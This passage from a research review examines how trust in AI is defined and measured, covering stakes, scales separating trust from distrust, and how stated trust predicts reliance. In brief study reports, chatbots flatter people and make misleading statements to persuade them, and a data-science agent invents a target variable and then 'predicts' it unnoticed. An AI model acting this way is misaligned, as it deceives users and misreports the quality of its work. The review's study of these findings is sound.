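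Trust can therefore fall in a "high-risk" condition because people have more to lose or because they expect the system to do worse. Only an experiment that changes the possible loss and keeps the system the same can separate these explanations. Johnson's comes closest among these four, and it found no change in rated trust. Ebinger and colleagues report that earlier results on behaviour conflict as well. In one study, people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions had worse consequences, but in another they followed navigation advice just as much when the situation was riskier.

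### Losses other than money and health

Johnson, Haduong and Smith, and Ebinger and colleagues all used money to create stakes, and Johnson added a story about illness. In Vereschak and colleagues' 2024 interviews with AI practitioners and decision subjects, several people also named health and money first. One research manager mentioned Maslow's hierarchy of needs and thought the basic risks were common to everyone, but added that "not everyone has the same priorities". Others preferred broader words such as "vulnerability" and "responsibility".

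An economics researcher had once applied for a loan, but it was the dating app Tinder that made them feel vulnerable, because its recommendations sometimes seemed to mean that "the algorithm says that I am ugly". A dating app would come near the bottom of most lists of dangerous applications. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that the field in which people use an AI isn't enough to determine how risky it is for them.

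The example also affects the definition of vulnerability. In most experiments, participants lose something when the AI is wrong, but someone whom an algorithm judges unattractive may be hurt most when they suspect it is right. The interviewee described the judgment as something "that I do not want to accept". The baker could have the same experience at the bank. If the system correctly predicts that his bakery would fail, he loses no money because of an error, but he still learns that a machine rated him a bad risk. His vulnerability depends on what the system does, as the definition requires, but not on whether it makes an error. Paying participants for correct answers can't reproduce this kind of loss.

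Decision subjects also worry about how other people will read their data. Vereschak and colleagues draw on earlier research about "algorithmic stigmatization", in which a system wrongly labels someone as, for example, likely to reoffend or to mistreat a child. People sometimes hand over more information than necessary to appear cooperative, which raises their risk of being labelled this way. For example, a baker who volunteers three extra years of bank statements to show good faith may be supplying data that leads to a refusal.

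Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues reviewed 102 articles for *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and sorted the possible losses from AI by who bears them. Professionals who work with an AI can lose their skills, professional identity and reputation. People affected by its output can lose privacy or dignity, or be treated unfairly. Society can end up with entrenched inequality or mass surveillance. They give the example of car insurers, who reportedly use thousands of data points to judge a customer, including whether she drinks tap or bottled water. An ordinary customer could not work out how that affected her premium.

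By this list, the loan officer risks more than a bad loan. If she follows the system on every file and it is always right, the bank loses nothing, but after five years she may no longer know how to assess a bakery's application, and the bank may question whether it still needs her. She could therefore reasonably expect the system to be accurate and still be unwilling to depend on it. A questionnaire only about accuracy would not capture this reluctance.

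Luhmann's distinction matters more for decision subjects than for users. On the three-element account, the baker can trust the system as soon as he knows about it, because his loan depends on it and he may expect it to treat him well. For Luhmann, he can trust it only if he has a choice. If every bank in town uses the same model, he can't avoid it, and the most he can have is confidence. If one bank offered to have a person decide his case instead, he would be taking a risk by choosing the model, and his confidence could turn into trust. Luhmann similarly thinks elections can turn some political confidence into trust, because voters can choose someone else.

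Luhmann adds that people who lack trust won't invest, while people who lack confidence feel alienated. Some of the decision subjects described something close to this alienation. One felt like part of the "statistics" and another said that AI had "filtered out" applicants like them. The loan applicant wanted to be able to negotiate with the system and point out what it had missed. On the three-element account, being able to do so might change how much the baker trusts the system, while on Luhmann's account it might be what makes trust possible.

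### What would show that stakes change the thing measured

Whether to call a trainee's attitude "trust" or "confidence" is partly a choice of words, and no experiment can settle it. Researchers can test the claim that answers given with nothing at stake can't substitute for answers given with something at stake.

A difference in average ratings wouldn't show that trust needs something at stake. If officers rated the system 5 out of 7 on invented files and 4 on real ones, stakes might just be a factor that lowers trust, and the question could still be measuring the same attitude. Equal averages wouldn't prove that the attitude was the same either. Johnson's two groups gave the same median rating, but they could have had different things in mind. Johnson also didn't compare stakes with no stakes, since even the low-stakes group had a bonus to lose. Participants in the baseline condition of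 Haduong and Smith's study could only gain, which is close to having nothing to lose. But the study took only one trust rating, after all three conditions, so it can't compare trust with and without a possible loss.

It would be more useful to test whether the ratings predict officers' decisions. The same officers could rate the same system twice, on invented files and on real ones, before deciding some real applications. If the ratings from the invented files predicted those decisions as well as the other ratings did, researchers could keep using cheap studies without stakes, whatever they called the attitude. If only the ratings made with real money at risk predicted the decisions, the two sets of ratings would be measuring different things.

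Researchers could also check whether the ratings depend on the same judgements. An officer might base her rating on how clearly the system writes when the files are invented, but on how often it has been wrong when they are real. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice from AI, tested whether the stakes of the decision changed how strongly five judgements, including the overall quality of the advice and concern about its safety, were associated with trust. It found no significant change (χ² = 11.52 with 5 degrees of freedom, p = .104). The stakes also didn't significantly change what was associated with people's intention to rely on the advice (p = .737).

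This is weak evidence against the idea that stakes turn the attitude into a different one. A χ² of 11.52 with 5 degrees of freedom would normally give a p-value of about .04, so the published figure probably includes a correction for running many tests, and the result for trust is closer to the threshold for significance than it looks. Intended reliance is also self-reported, so the study can't show whether stakes change the link between what people say and what they do.

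## Whether questionnaires can separate trust from distrust and from judged trustworthiness

Most questionnaires about trust ask people to rate a list of statements. AI researchers most often use a list of 12 that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements are positive, such as "The system is reliable" and "I can trust the system", and five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues reverse the negative answers, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 into a single trust score.

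This method assumes that distrust is the low end of trust. It also assumes that when a loan officer calls a system reliable, she is reporting her trust in it and not just her opinion of it. Researchers dispute both assumptions.

### One scale or two attitudes

Jian and colleagues put trust and distrust on one scale because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed, with correlations of about −0.95. According to Scharowski and Perrig's *Distrust in (X)AI* (2023), Schoorman, Mayer and Davis later defended the same view. They argued that separating trust from distrust adds little if the two are opposites, and that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had merely reversed questions about trust.

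Lewicki, McAllister and Bies proposed the rival view in 1998. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, explain that on this view trust depends on whether a person expects benefits from someone, and distrust on whether she expects harm. Someone with low trust lacks hope and confidence, while someone with high distrust is wary and watchful. A person can have both high trust and high distrust, and then pursues the opportunities a relationship offers while monitoring its risks.

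Suppose a loan officer has used the bank's system for three years. It has caught many bad loans that she would have approved, but it occasionally approves an absurdly large loan. She follows it on most files and reads every large approval twice. Her new colleague has never used the system and has no reason to expect either good or harm from it. If the first officer answered 6 to all 12 statements and the second answered 2, Jian's method would give them scores of 4.3 and 3.7. These scores are close, although the first officer strongly trusts and distrusts the system and the second has little trust or distrust in it.

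A defender of the single scale can reply that the first officer's two attitudes concern different loans. Most examples of people holding both attitudes are open to this reply. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems and distrusts it to find scientific literature. If she filled in a one-dimensional scale for each task, she would score high for poems and low for literature, so the example doesn't require a second dimension. A better example would be a patient who expects one treatment both to help and to harm him, as people often do with strong drugs.

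Some authors want to measure distrust separately because they think distrust is useful. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that an officer who trusts an AI system less will follow less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice. To reject only the bad advice, she needs to be able to find reasons not to rely on the system in a particular case. Peters and Visser therefore recommend a "healthy" amount of distrust alongside trust.

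Visser and Peters are right that low trust isn't enough, but the useful part of their proposal is the habit of looking for reasons. A loan officer might have this habit because the bank trained her to check large loans, even if she doesn't expect the system to fail. Another officer who does expect it to fail might reject its advice without looking. In their survey with colleagues, Visser and Peters acknowledge that there have been few attempts to test the two-attitude view and that much of the work behind it repeats common-sense assumptions.

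### How answers can reveal more than one attitude

The main test so far is factor analysis, a statistical method. Researchers can't observe attitudes, so they assume that attitudes cause people's answers and that answers with the same cause rise and fall together from person to person.

Suppose there is only one attitude, and it correlates at 0.9 with each positive answer and at 0.8 with each negative answer once reversed. Two positive answers should then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, two reversed negative answers at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a positive and a reversed negative answer at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the mixed pairs correlate at only 0.5, one attitude can't explain the data, but two attitudes can if they correlate with each other at 0.5 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.69.

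Researchers fit both models to the data and compare how far each one's predictions are from the observed correlations. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, which measures error and should ideally be below 0.06.

### What the validation studies found

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's scale on 1,485 Americans, replacing "the system" with "the AI". Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot answering simple questions and one of a self-driving car in a city. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. When the chatbot failed, it gave answers such as that the sky is brown, and when the car failed, it appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian. A model that treated trust and distrust as two attitudes fitted much better than a model that treated them as one, which fitted badly, though the better model still missed the target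 for RMSEA. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust and never to combine them.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave the same 12 statements to people who had read short stories about AI systems, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. In the first study, the answers of 270 people sorted the statements into two groups, but "I am wary of the system" belonged about equally to both. In the second study, with another 270 people, a model that treated trust and distrust as two attitudes fitted well if wariness counted as distrust. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* also found that a two-attitude model fitted Chinese adults' answers to a translation of the scale (CFI 0.97, RMSEA 0.05).

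The most recent study, *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), developed a new scale for health advice. Each of 385 people in Britain read a description of a real patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and waiting. They then read an AI's advice, chose again, and rated five statements about trust in the advice and five about distrust.

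| Study | Statements | People | Fit with one attitude | Fit with two attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Jian's 12 | 1,485 | CFI 0.887, RMSEA 0.157 | CFI 0.952, RMSEA 0.103 |
| McGrath and colleagues | Jian's 12 | 270 | None given | CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09 |
| Kopka and colleagues | 10 new ones | 385 | Significantly worse than with two | CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07 |

In all of these studies, a single attitude doesn't explain the answers well, but that doesn't mean many people feel strong trust and strong distrust at once. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, trust and distrust moved in opposite directions whenever the AI got better or worse. For example, when the chatbot gave wrong answers, average trust in it fell from 4.57 to 2.00 and average distrust rose from 2.31 to 4.81. None of the videos gave viewers a reason to feel both, such as a car that drives well for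 an hour and then nearly hits someone.

### Two factors from wording alone

The more serious objection is that negatively worded statements can produce a second factor even if respondents have only one attitude. Scharowski and Perrig explain several ways this can happen. Careless respondents get used to agreeing and don't notice that a statement is negative, and one study found that they can distort the results if they make up 10 per cent of the sample. Others understand a negative statement differently from how the researchers meant it. People with no strong opinion may mildly agree with both a statement and its opposite.

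The positive and negative statements in a well-known questionnaire about how easy software is to use also split into two factors. Lewis and Sauro recommended still treating it as a measure of one thing, because there was no theory on which ease and difficulty would be separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues accept that positive and negative wording could explain their result too, but reply that there is such a theory for trust. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it means the factor analysis adds little support of its own.

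Carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation. Scharowski and colleagues excluded only six people for admitting to poor answers, and Kopka and colleagues excluded eight of 393 for failing attention checks. A general tendency to choose high or low numbers is harder to rule out. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust and distrust are distinct partly because they relate differently to emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and negative emotions correlated at 0.46 with distrust but only −0.32 with trust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations in each pair should differ only in sign. But a tendency to choose high or low numbers throughout would produce the same pattern, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones.

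Another problem with Jian's statements is that the positive and negative ones are about different things. The negative ones mention deception, underhanded behaviour and harm, while several of the positive ones are about whether the system is dependable. An officer might think the system is unreliable but honest. Her answers would then separate into two groups because she has separate opinions of its competence and its honesty, and neither group would be a pure measure of distrust.

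Kopka and colleagues' statements match more closely. One says the person feels "comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and another that she feels "uncomfortable with the idea of following the AI's advice". All the statements concern one piece of advice, so people can't be trusting it for one task and distrusting it for another. It is hard to see how someone could strongly agree with both of those statements. Other pairs in the list could both be true, such as that the advice will help and that it could pose health risks.

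Trust and distrust were nearly opposites in Kopka and colleagues' study, with a correlation of −0.84. A common rule treats two attitudes as distinct only if each is tied more closely to its own questionnaire statements than to the other attitude. Trust and distrust pass narrowly. The average correlations among their statements suggest ties of about 0.87 and 0.85, against 0.84 between the two attitudes. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which uses a different scale, applied the same rule to people's views of an AI's benevolence and integrity. Those views correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them.

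The way they chose the statements may also have helped separate trust from distrust. They had a language model write 60 statements from separate definitions of trust and distrust. A program then discarded statements that didn't reliably group together by meaning, and experts cut the remaining 28 to ten. Statements that fell between trust and distrust were therefore less likely to survive, and a scale without them will tend to show two clear groups.

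A better test would vary the wording and the subject independently. Researchers could add a negative statement about competence, such as "The system is unreliable", and a statement about watchfulness without negative wording, such as "I check the system's recommendations closely". If answers about unreliability correlated with answers about deception, wording would be the more likely explanation. If they correlated with answers to the positive statements about reliability, and answers about watchfulness correlated with those about deception, there would be better evidence that distrust is a separate attitude. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a national survey in China, shows why one negative statement isn't enough. Its reversed statement about wariness barely correlated with a positive statement about competence, although the scale's designers meant both to measure the same thing. People may have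 misread the reversed statement, or they may have been wary of technology that they thought competent.

Kopka and colleagues suggest that citing sources might reduce people's distrust of health advice without increasing their trust. An experiment that found this would be stronger evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes than another well-fitting model would be, provided that the trust and distrust statements were equally sensitive. For now, the evidence is enough to show that averaging responses to all of Jian's statements can hide information, but not that this information reflects a second attitude.

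### Asking about the system or about the person

Questionnaires also mix trust with perceived trustworthiness. Jian's "The system is dependable" describes the system, while "I can trust the system" describes the person's attitude to it. "I am familiar with the system" describes neither, and in McGrath and colleagues' data it was the statement least related to the total score. A person can be familiar with a system without trusting it, as when an officer has spent years correcting its mistakes.

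Whether this mixture is a problem depends on the definition of trust. Calling a system reliable comes close to expressing trust in Lee and See's sense, but not in Mayer and colleagues' sense, which requires a willingness to be vulnerable. Kopka and colleagues accept the argument that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

This criticism partly applies to their own scale. They told the language model that trust is a "willingness to follow health advice", but none of the five trust statements is about willingness to follow it. Three are about feelings, and two are about whether the advice will lead to better health or good decisions, which is a judgement of the advice. The scale is closer to Lee and See's definition than to the one they gave the model.

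Everett and colleagues think it may be neither possible nor desirable to separate trust from judged trustworthiness, since a person's view of how well a system performs can itself reasonably count as trust. McGrath and colleagues' short version of Jian's scale gives this view some support. Its three statements are that the person is confident in the assistant, that it is reliable, and that she can trust it. The answers were so consistent (a reliability coefficient, α, of 0.97) that they must have correlated with each other at about 0.9 on average. People who had just read about the assistant hardly distinguished between its reliability and their trust.

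But they had little reason to, because the story was a few sentences long and described only how well the assistant had served them last time. A loan officer who has used a system for years also knows how good she is at her own job, whether her manager will blame her for mistakes and how she feels about taking advice from software. These things can affect her willingness to rely on the system without changing her view of how often it is right.

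Everett and colleagues also say that judged ability and trust are not identical, because the two don't correlate perfectly. They give no figure, and the source they cite at that point is about trust in people generally. An imperfect correlation is also weak evidence, since even answers to the same question asked twice rarely match exactly. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) provides more useful numbers. Its scale measures trust in an AI's competence and emotional trust separately, and the two correlated at only 0.56. Answers to the questions within each group were very consistent, so random error probably doesn't explain the gap. Someone who accepts that feelings are part of trust can conclude that judging an AI competent is different from trusting it, but if trust is only an expectation of good performance, one can say that the study measured trust and liking.

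### From cues to a judgement

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* offers a model of how people judge trustworthiness, based on psychological theories about how people judge each other's personalities. We can't see directly how outgoing a stranger is, so we go by cues such as her colourful clothes and how much she talks. Similarly, the loan officer can't see directly how trustworthy the bank's system is and has to infer it from cues.

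According to the model, the accuracy of the officer's judgement depends on four things. A cue has to be *relevant*, meaning that it reflects the system's trustworthiness, and *available*. She then has to *detect* it and *utilise* it, which means giving it suitable weight. The system's error rate on bakeries over the past five years would be a very relevant cue, but the bank may not have published it. If it has, the officer may never open the page, or she may read the figure and not realise that one error in ten is worse than her own record. The expensive-looking logo on her screen is available and easy to detect but irrelevant to whether the system is right.

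The model also describes how judgements spread between people. An inspector examines the bank's system and gives it a certificate. The officer takes the certificate as a cue and tells her colleagues that the system is good, and her recommendation becomes a cue for them. A dozen people may hold the same high opinion because of one inspection, and if the inspector made a mistake, they will all share it.

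This is a reason to measure perceived trustworthiness separately from trust in a questionnaire. If an officer reports little trust in a good system, a researcher with only one mixed score can't tell why. The officer may have missed the evidence that the system is good, in which case better information could help. Or she may know that it is good but be unwilling to depend on it because she could lose her job over a wrong decision. The model represents these two causes separately.

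However, a questionnaire about perceived trustworthiness records only the final judgement. Two officers can both give the system 6 out of 7 for reliability, one because of its track record and the other because of the certificate. To find out which cues they used, a researcher would have to ask them, or change the cues and see whether the ratings change.

### Questions about vulnerability

If trust exists only where a person is vulnerable, a trust questionnaire should measure whether she is, but few do. Of the 12 scales that Everett and colleagues list, only the 12-item human–computer trust scale has a subscale for perceived risk, with a sample item stating that "there could be negative consequences" when using the system. A newer 30-item scale has a subscale for vigilance, with items such as "I am careful when using" the system. Other scales include items about uncertainty. In the older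 25-item scale by Madsen and Gregor, for example, people say whether they believe the system's advice even when they "don't know for certain that it is correct".

The scale in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* also has a factor for perceived risk, and Kopka and colleagues ask whether following the advice could pose health risks. Jian's scale has one statement about harm, that the system's action "will have a harmful or injurious outcome", but it doesn't specify to whom.

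Jian's questionnaire includes a statement about harm but doesn't treat risk as a condition of trust. The scoring reverses the rating for that statement and adds it to the total, so a person who sees no possibility of harm gets a higher trust score. An officer who thinks the system can't fail would get the highest score, yet Jacovi and colleagues would say she doesn't trust it at all. To treat vulnerability as a condition, researchers would need to keep the questions about possible loss out of the trust score and use them to decide whose scores count as trust.

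Scharowski and colleagues asked viewers to rate risk separately. They chose Lee and See's definition partly because it emphasizes vulnerability, and they used a self-driving car as their high-risk example. But the viewers watched videos of an AI that could not affect them. They gave their highest average trust rating to the chatbot that answered simple questions correctly, and rated that scene's risk at 8 out of 100. By the three-element account, the study tested how well the scale measures confidence rather than trust.

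## How far stated trust predicts reliance and compliance

People's ratings of their trust in a system predict what they do with its advice, but only weakly in most studies. How weak the link looks depends partly on which behaviour researchers measure.

The words "compliance" and "reliance" came to AI from research on alarms. Meyer used them in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) for two ways of responding to a warning system. Suppose a bank installs a program that flashes when an application looks like fraud. An officer complies if she investigates when it flashes, and she relies on it if she passes a file unchecked because it hasn't flashed. If the program often flashes at honest applicants, she may learn to ignore the flashes but still pass the files it doesn't flag. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*,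 suggested the same distinction. The students in it kept responding to invalid warnings until the end, so people can comply with a warning system without good reason.

A credit model that recommends "approve" or "refuse" on every file is never silent, so its users can't rely on it in Meyer's sense. Researchers who study such systems mostly use "reliance" to mean following the recommendation, which Meyer would call compliance. The standard measures use this newer meaning, so "overreliance" below counts how often people comply with wrong advice.

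### Counting one officer's decisions

Suppose a bank tests a loan officer on 20 old loans whose outcomes it knows, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An AI system gives the right recommendation on 15 loans and the wrong one on 5. The officer accepts 13 of the right recommendations and 4 of the wrong ones.

Her *agreement rate* is 17 out of 20, or 85 per cent. Her *overreliance*, the share of wrong recommendations that she accepts, is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. Her *underreliance*, the share of right recommendations that she rejects, is 2 out of 15, or 13 per cent. There are only two possible answers, so she is right whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation. She therefore makes 14 right decisions, one fewer than if she had accepted every recommendation.

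The agreement rate doesn't show whether the recommendations a person accepts are right. A colleague who accepts all 15 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones also agrees with the system 17 times, but he gets 18 loans right because he rejects the other 3 wrong recommendations.

### Why researchers ask for a first decision

None of these figures shows whether the advice changed the officer's mind. She may have accepted a recommendation because she already thought the same. To find out, researchers ask her to record her own answer before she sees the advice. They can then calculate her *switch rate*, which is how often she switches to the system's answer when it differs from hers.

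Raees and Papangelis describe two further measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of a person's wrong first answers that they correct when the system is right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of their right first answers that they keep when the system is wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the system agreed from the start.

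The table shows two ways in which the officer could have reached exactly the same final decisions.

| | If she is a good judge of loans | If she is a poor judge of loans |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Switch rate | 3 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Relative self-reliance | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
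| Overreliance | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

If she is a good judge, the system's advice led her to abandon two right answers and corrected only one mistake, so she would have done better without it. If she is a poor judge, the advice corrected five mistakes and caused none. In that case, all four of the wrong recommendations she accepted matched what she already thought, so calling them overreliance is misleading. A researcher who showed her the advice before recording her own answers couldn't tell which case was true.

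The relative measures have a weakness too, because they can rest on very few cases. For example, the poor judge's perfect self-reliance score comes from a single loan.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people to decide before and after seeing the advice. Many researchers hoped that a first decision would reduce overreliance, since someone who has already thought about a case can compare the advice with their own decision.

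### Advice on fifteen students

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested this hope and measured stated trust in the same experiment. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw grades, exam results, family background and tuition debts for 15 second-year students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Students at risk of dropping out could get extra support.

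A simulated AI also made a prediction for each of the 15 students and was right about 11 (73 per cent). The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made a first decision before they saw it. One group in each half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts about the student that best fitted the prediction. Participants filled in a shortened version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire before they learned whether any of their decisions were right.

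The average trust score was 3.22 out of 5. Participants agreed with the AI 73 per cent of the time, and those who had made a first decision switched in 35 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and the switch rate, which means that stated trust accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in each. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure both.

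Making a first decision increased overreliance, raising the odds that a participant would accept a wrong prediction by a factor of about 1.6 (β = 0.46, p = .001). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. Researchers need participants to make a first decision to measure switching, so the procedure itself may make people easier to mislead.

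Whether people made their own decision before seeing the advice or saw it immediately had no overall effect on stated trust, but it changed the effect of explanations. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 among those who decided first and 3.09 among those who did not. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25. A researcher who tested explanations in only one of these set-ups could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

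Earlier comparisons were more encouraging. Spillner and colleagues cite three. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had decided first. In another, deciding first improved people's performance, and in the third it reduced both overreliance and stated trust. They suggest that performance could improve just because people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are, but that doesn't explain the radiologists, who agreed less. Professionals may be more likely to defend their first answer than online participants paid a flat fee of £3, though nobody has tested this directly.

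Because participants received a flat fee, they lost nothing if a student dropped out. On the three-element account, the questionnaire therefore measured their confidence in the AI rather than their trust, which changes what the correlation means.

### Stronger, weaker and reversed links

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a stronger link, with a correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and how often participants used the AI's predictions. The 208 participants looked at eight factual claims that an AI had judged true or false, and could open the documents it had based its verdicts on. For each claim, they chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research. They used the prediction 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong.

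The figure may be higher partly because deciding whether to use an AI's verdict or look further is almost a trust question in itself, and the questionnaire asked about people's intentions as well as their beliefs. But the figure deserves some caution, because Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation between trust and use within each of their three groups. The overall correlation could still be positive only if the groups differed a lot from each other. The study found no such differences, so one set of figures is probably wrong. The participants' comments do support a positive link. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

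Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared ratings and behaviour over several conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In one experiment, the chatbot argued for the right answer in either all or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered correctly and with confidence.

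When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, their ratings were consistent with their behaviour. They rated the chatbot with the good record as more reliable and less deceptive, and in the fifth conversation it persuaded 67 per cent of them to give up their right answer, against 21 per cent for the chatbot that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the chatbot's record still affected how deceptive participants thought it was, but it made no significant difference to whether they followed it. The bad chatbot persuaded 48 per cent of them and the good one 38 per cent.

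People who report more trust in an AI sometimes rely on it less. *Guided By AI* (2024) describes a study in which people who knew a task well reported more trust in their AI teammate than others did, but followed its suggestions less. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who said they knew about universities trusted the AI more but didn't agree with it more often. People who know enough to judge a system's answers may see that most of them are good, but not need them.

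### Following without trust

The simplest reason people follow a system they don't trust is that they have no alternative. The students who complained about AI's maths still used it in the middle of the night, when they had no other help. Officers who are required to accept every recommendation likewise follow the system whether or not they trust it.

Lack of time can make people depend on systems they would otherwise not choose. Kim and colleagues asked users of the bird app to imagine a game show in which they could win or lose money by identifying birds using a single source. Some said they would choose the app if they had to answer quickly but would prefer a good field guide or other birdwatchers if they had more time, though their opinion of the app was the same in both cases.

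People can also follow a recommendation because the argument for it convinces them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot with a good record persuaded 67 per cent of people when it could discuss the question, but only 25 per cent when it just stated its answer. A loan officer who agrees with the system's reasons for refusing a baker doesn't have to trust the system, since she might accept the same reasons from a stranger. A convincing argument can still be wrong. Chatbots in the experiment succeeded more often when they flattered people or made misleading statements, but the researchers didn't randomly assign these tactics, so the tactics may not have caused the success.

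Finally, some agreement that looks like following the AI is coincidence. Spillner and colleagues point out that a person whose first answers usually match the AI's will have a high agreement rate even if she ignores the AI.

### Trusting without following

People who trust a system may still want to check its answers or do the work themselves. In Warren and colleagues' study, people who trusted the AI more used the evidence less (r = −0.29), but the correlation was small, so many who trusted it must have looked at the evidence anyway. Checking sometimes leads a person to reject the advice. Kim and colleagues' participants doubted that the app could identify a sick bird when a vet couldn't. One reasoned that its makers hadn't trained it on sick birds, so she had good reason to trust it on the birds in her garden but not on this one.

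Social barriers to asking sometimes keep people from relying on the sources they trust most. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to them less for this reason. A university campaign to increase trust in its tutors might therefore not change students' behaviour.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that a worker may think an AI agent is highly accurate and still keep a task because it is personally meaningful or because she wants to be its author. An agent here is an AI system that carries out work in many steps, such as writing and running code, with little supervision.

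### Handing whole tasks to an agent

An AI agent may not give a single recommendation to accept or reject, so Ma and colleagues measured how much of the work people did themselves. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Before starting, participants rated themselves on a five-point scale from letting the agent work alone to being fully involved. Two researchers later rated them on the same scale from recordings of their work.

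Participants' intended and actual involvement often differed. Seven of the 12 participants with little experience of data science were less involved than they had said they would be, and none was more involved. Of the eight experts, some were more involved than they had said and others less. One designer said that he would lead the work, but sent the agent only two messages, one of them a copy of the whole assignment. Another designer, who trusted AI less than any other participant did, relied on it because she lacked the skill to do without it, though she said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it."

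As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, some of the gap between what participants said and did arises because they described how they usually work, while the task was unfamiliar to many of them. One expert who trusted AI and normally read only its summaries said he would start more manually with data he didn't know.

Participants who trusted the agent more were also much more confident in the finished work (ρ = 0.68), but their work wasn't measurably better. The company's data didn't record who had left, so the agent tended to invent a substitute and then "predict" it from the same figures it had used to invent it. This mistake appeared in 11 of the 15 models, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed it. With only 20 participants, the correlations are uncertain, but the mistake illustrates why a worker's confidence in an agent's output is a poor guide to its quality.

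Agents may also bring back Meyer's older sense of reliance, which is treating a system's silence as a sign that all is well. Ma and colleagues observe that people can increasingly switch off an agent's requests for approval. Someone who does so and leaves the agent unattended is relying on it in this sense. An agreement rate can't capture this reliance because the agent presents nothing for the person to agree with.

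### Whether trust can show appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis prefer a stricter definition, from Schemmer and colleagues, which requires that a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. A loan officer who copies every recommendation from a system that is right 75 per cent of the time may make better decisions than she would alone, but by this definition she isn't relying on it appropriately, because she also copies its mistakes.

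Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores are weak evidence of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 20 used questionnaires, which recorded people's impressions but couldn't show whether those people would spot bad advice. For example, someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, even if they are both wrong.

Their argument is mostly conceptual. They didn't pool the correlations between trust and behaviour, and they selected studies that already measured appropriate reliance objectively. Still, the loan case supports them because, as Peters and Visser pointed out, a change in trust affects how people treat both good and bad advice. If the officer's trust rose until she accepted every recommendation, her underreliance would fall from 2 out of 15 to zero, but her overreliance would rise from 4 out of 5 to all 5.

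Even well-founded trust can lead people to accept wrong advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen the chatbot get four answers right had good grounds for trusting it, but they were about three times as likely to give up a right answer for its wrong one as people who had seen it fail. A researcher who looked at all five conversations might judge them more kindly, since a chatbot that has been right four times out of four is usually worth listening to.

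Trust scores are more informative when people choose between systems. If one bank's model is right 95 per cent of the time and another's 60 per cent, officers who trust the better model more will probably make better decisions overall. The scores then help show whether people rely on the right system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

### Noisy measures and general questions

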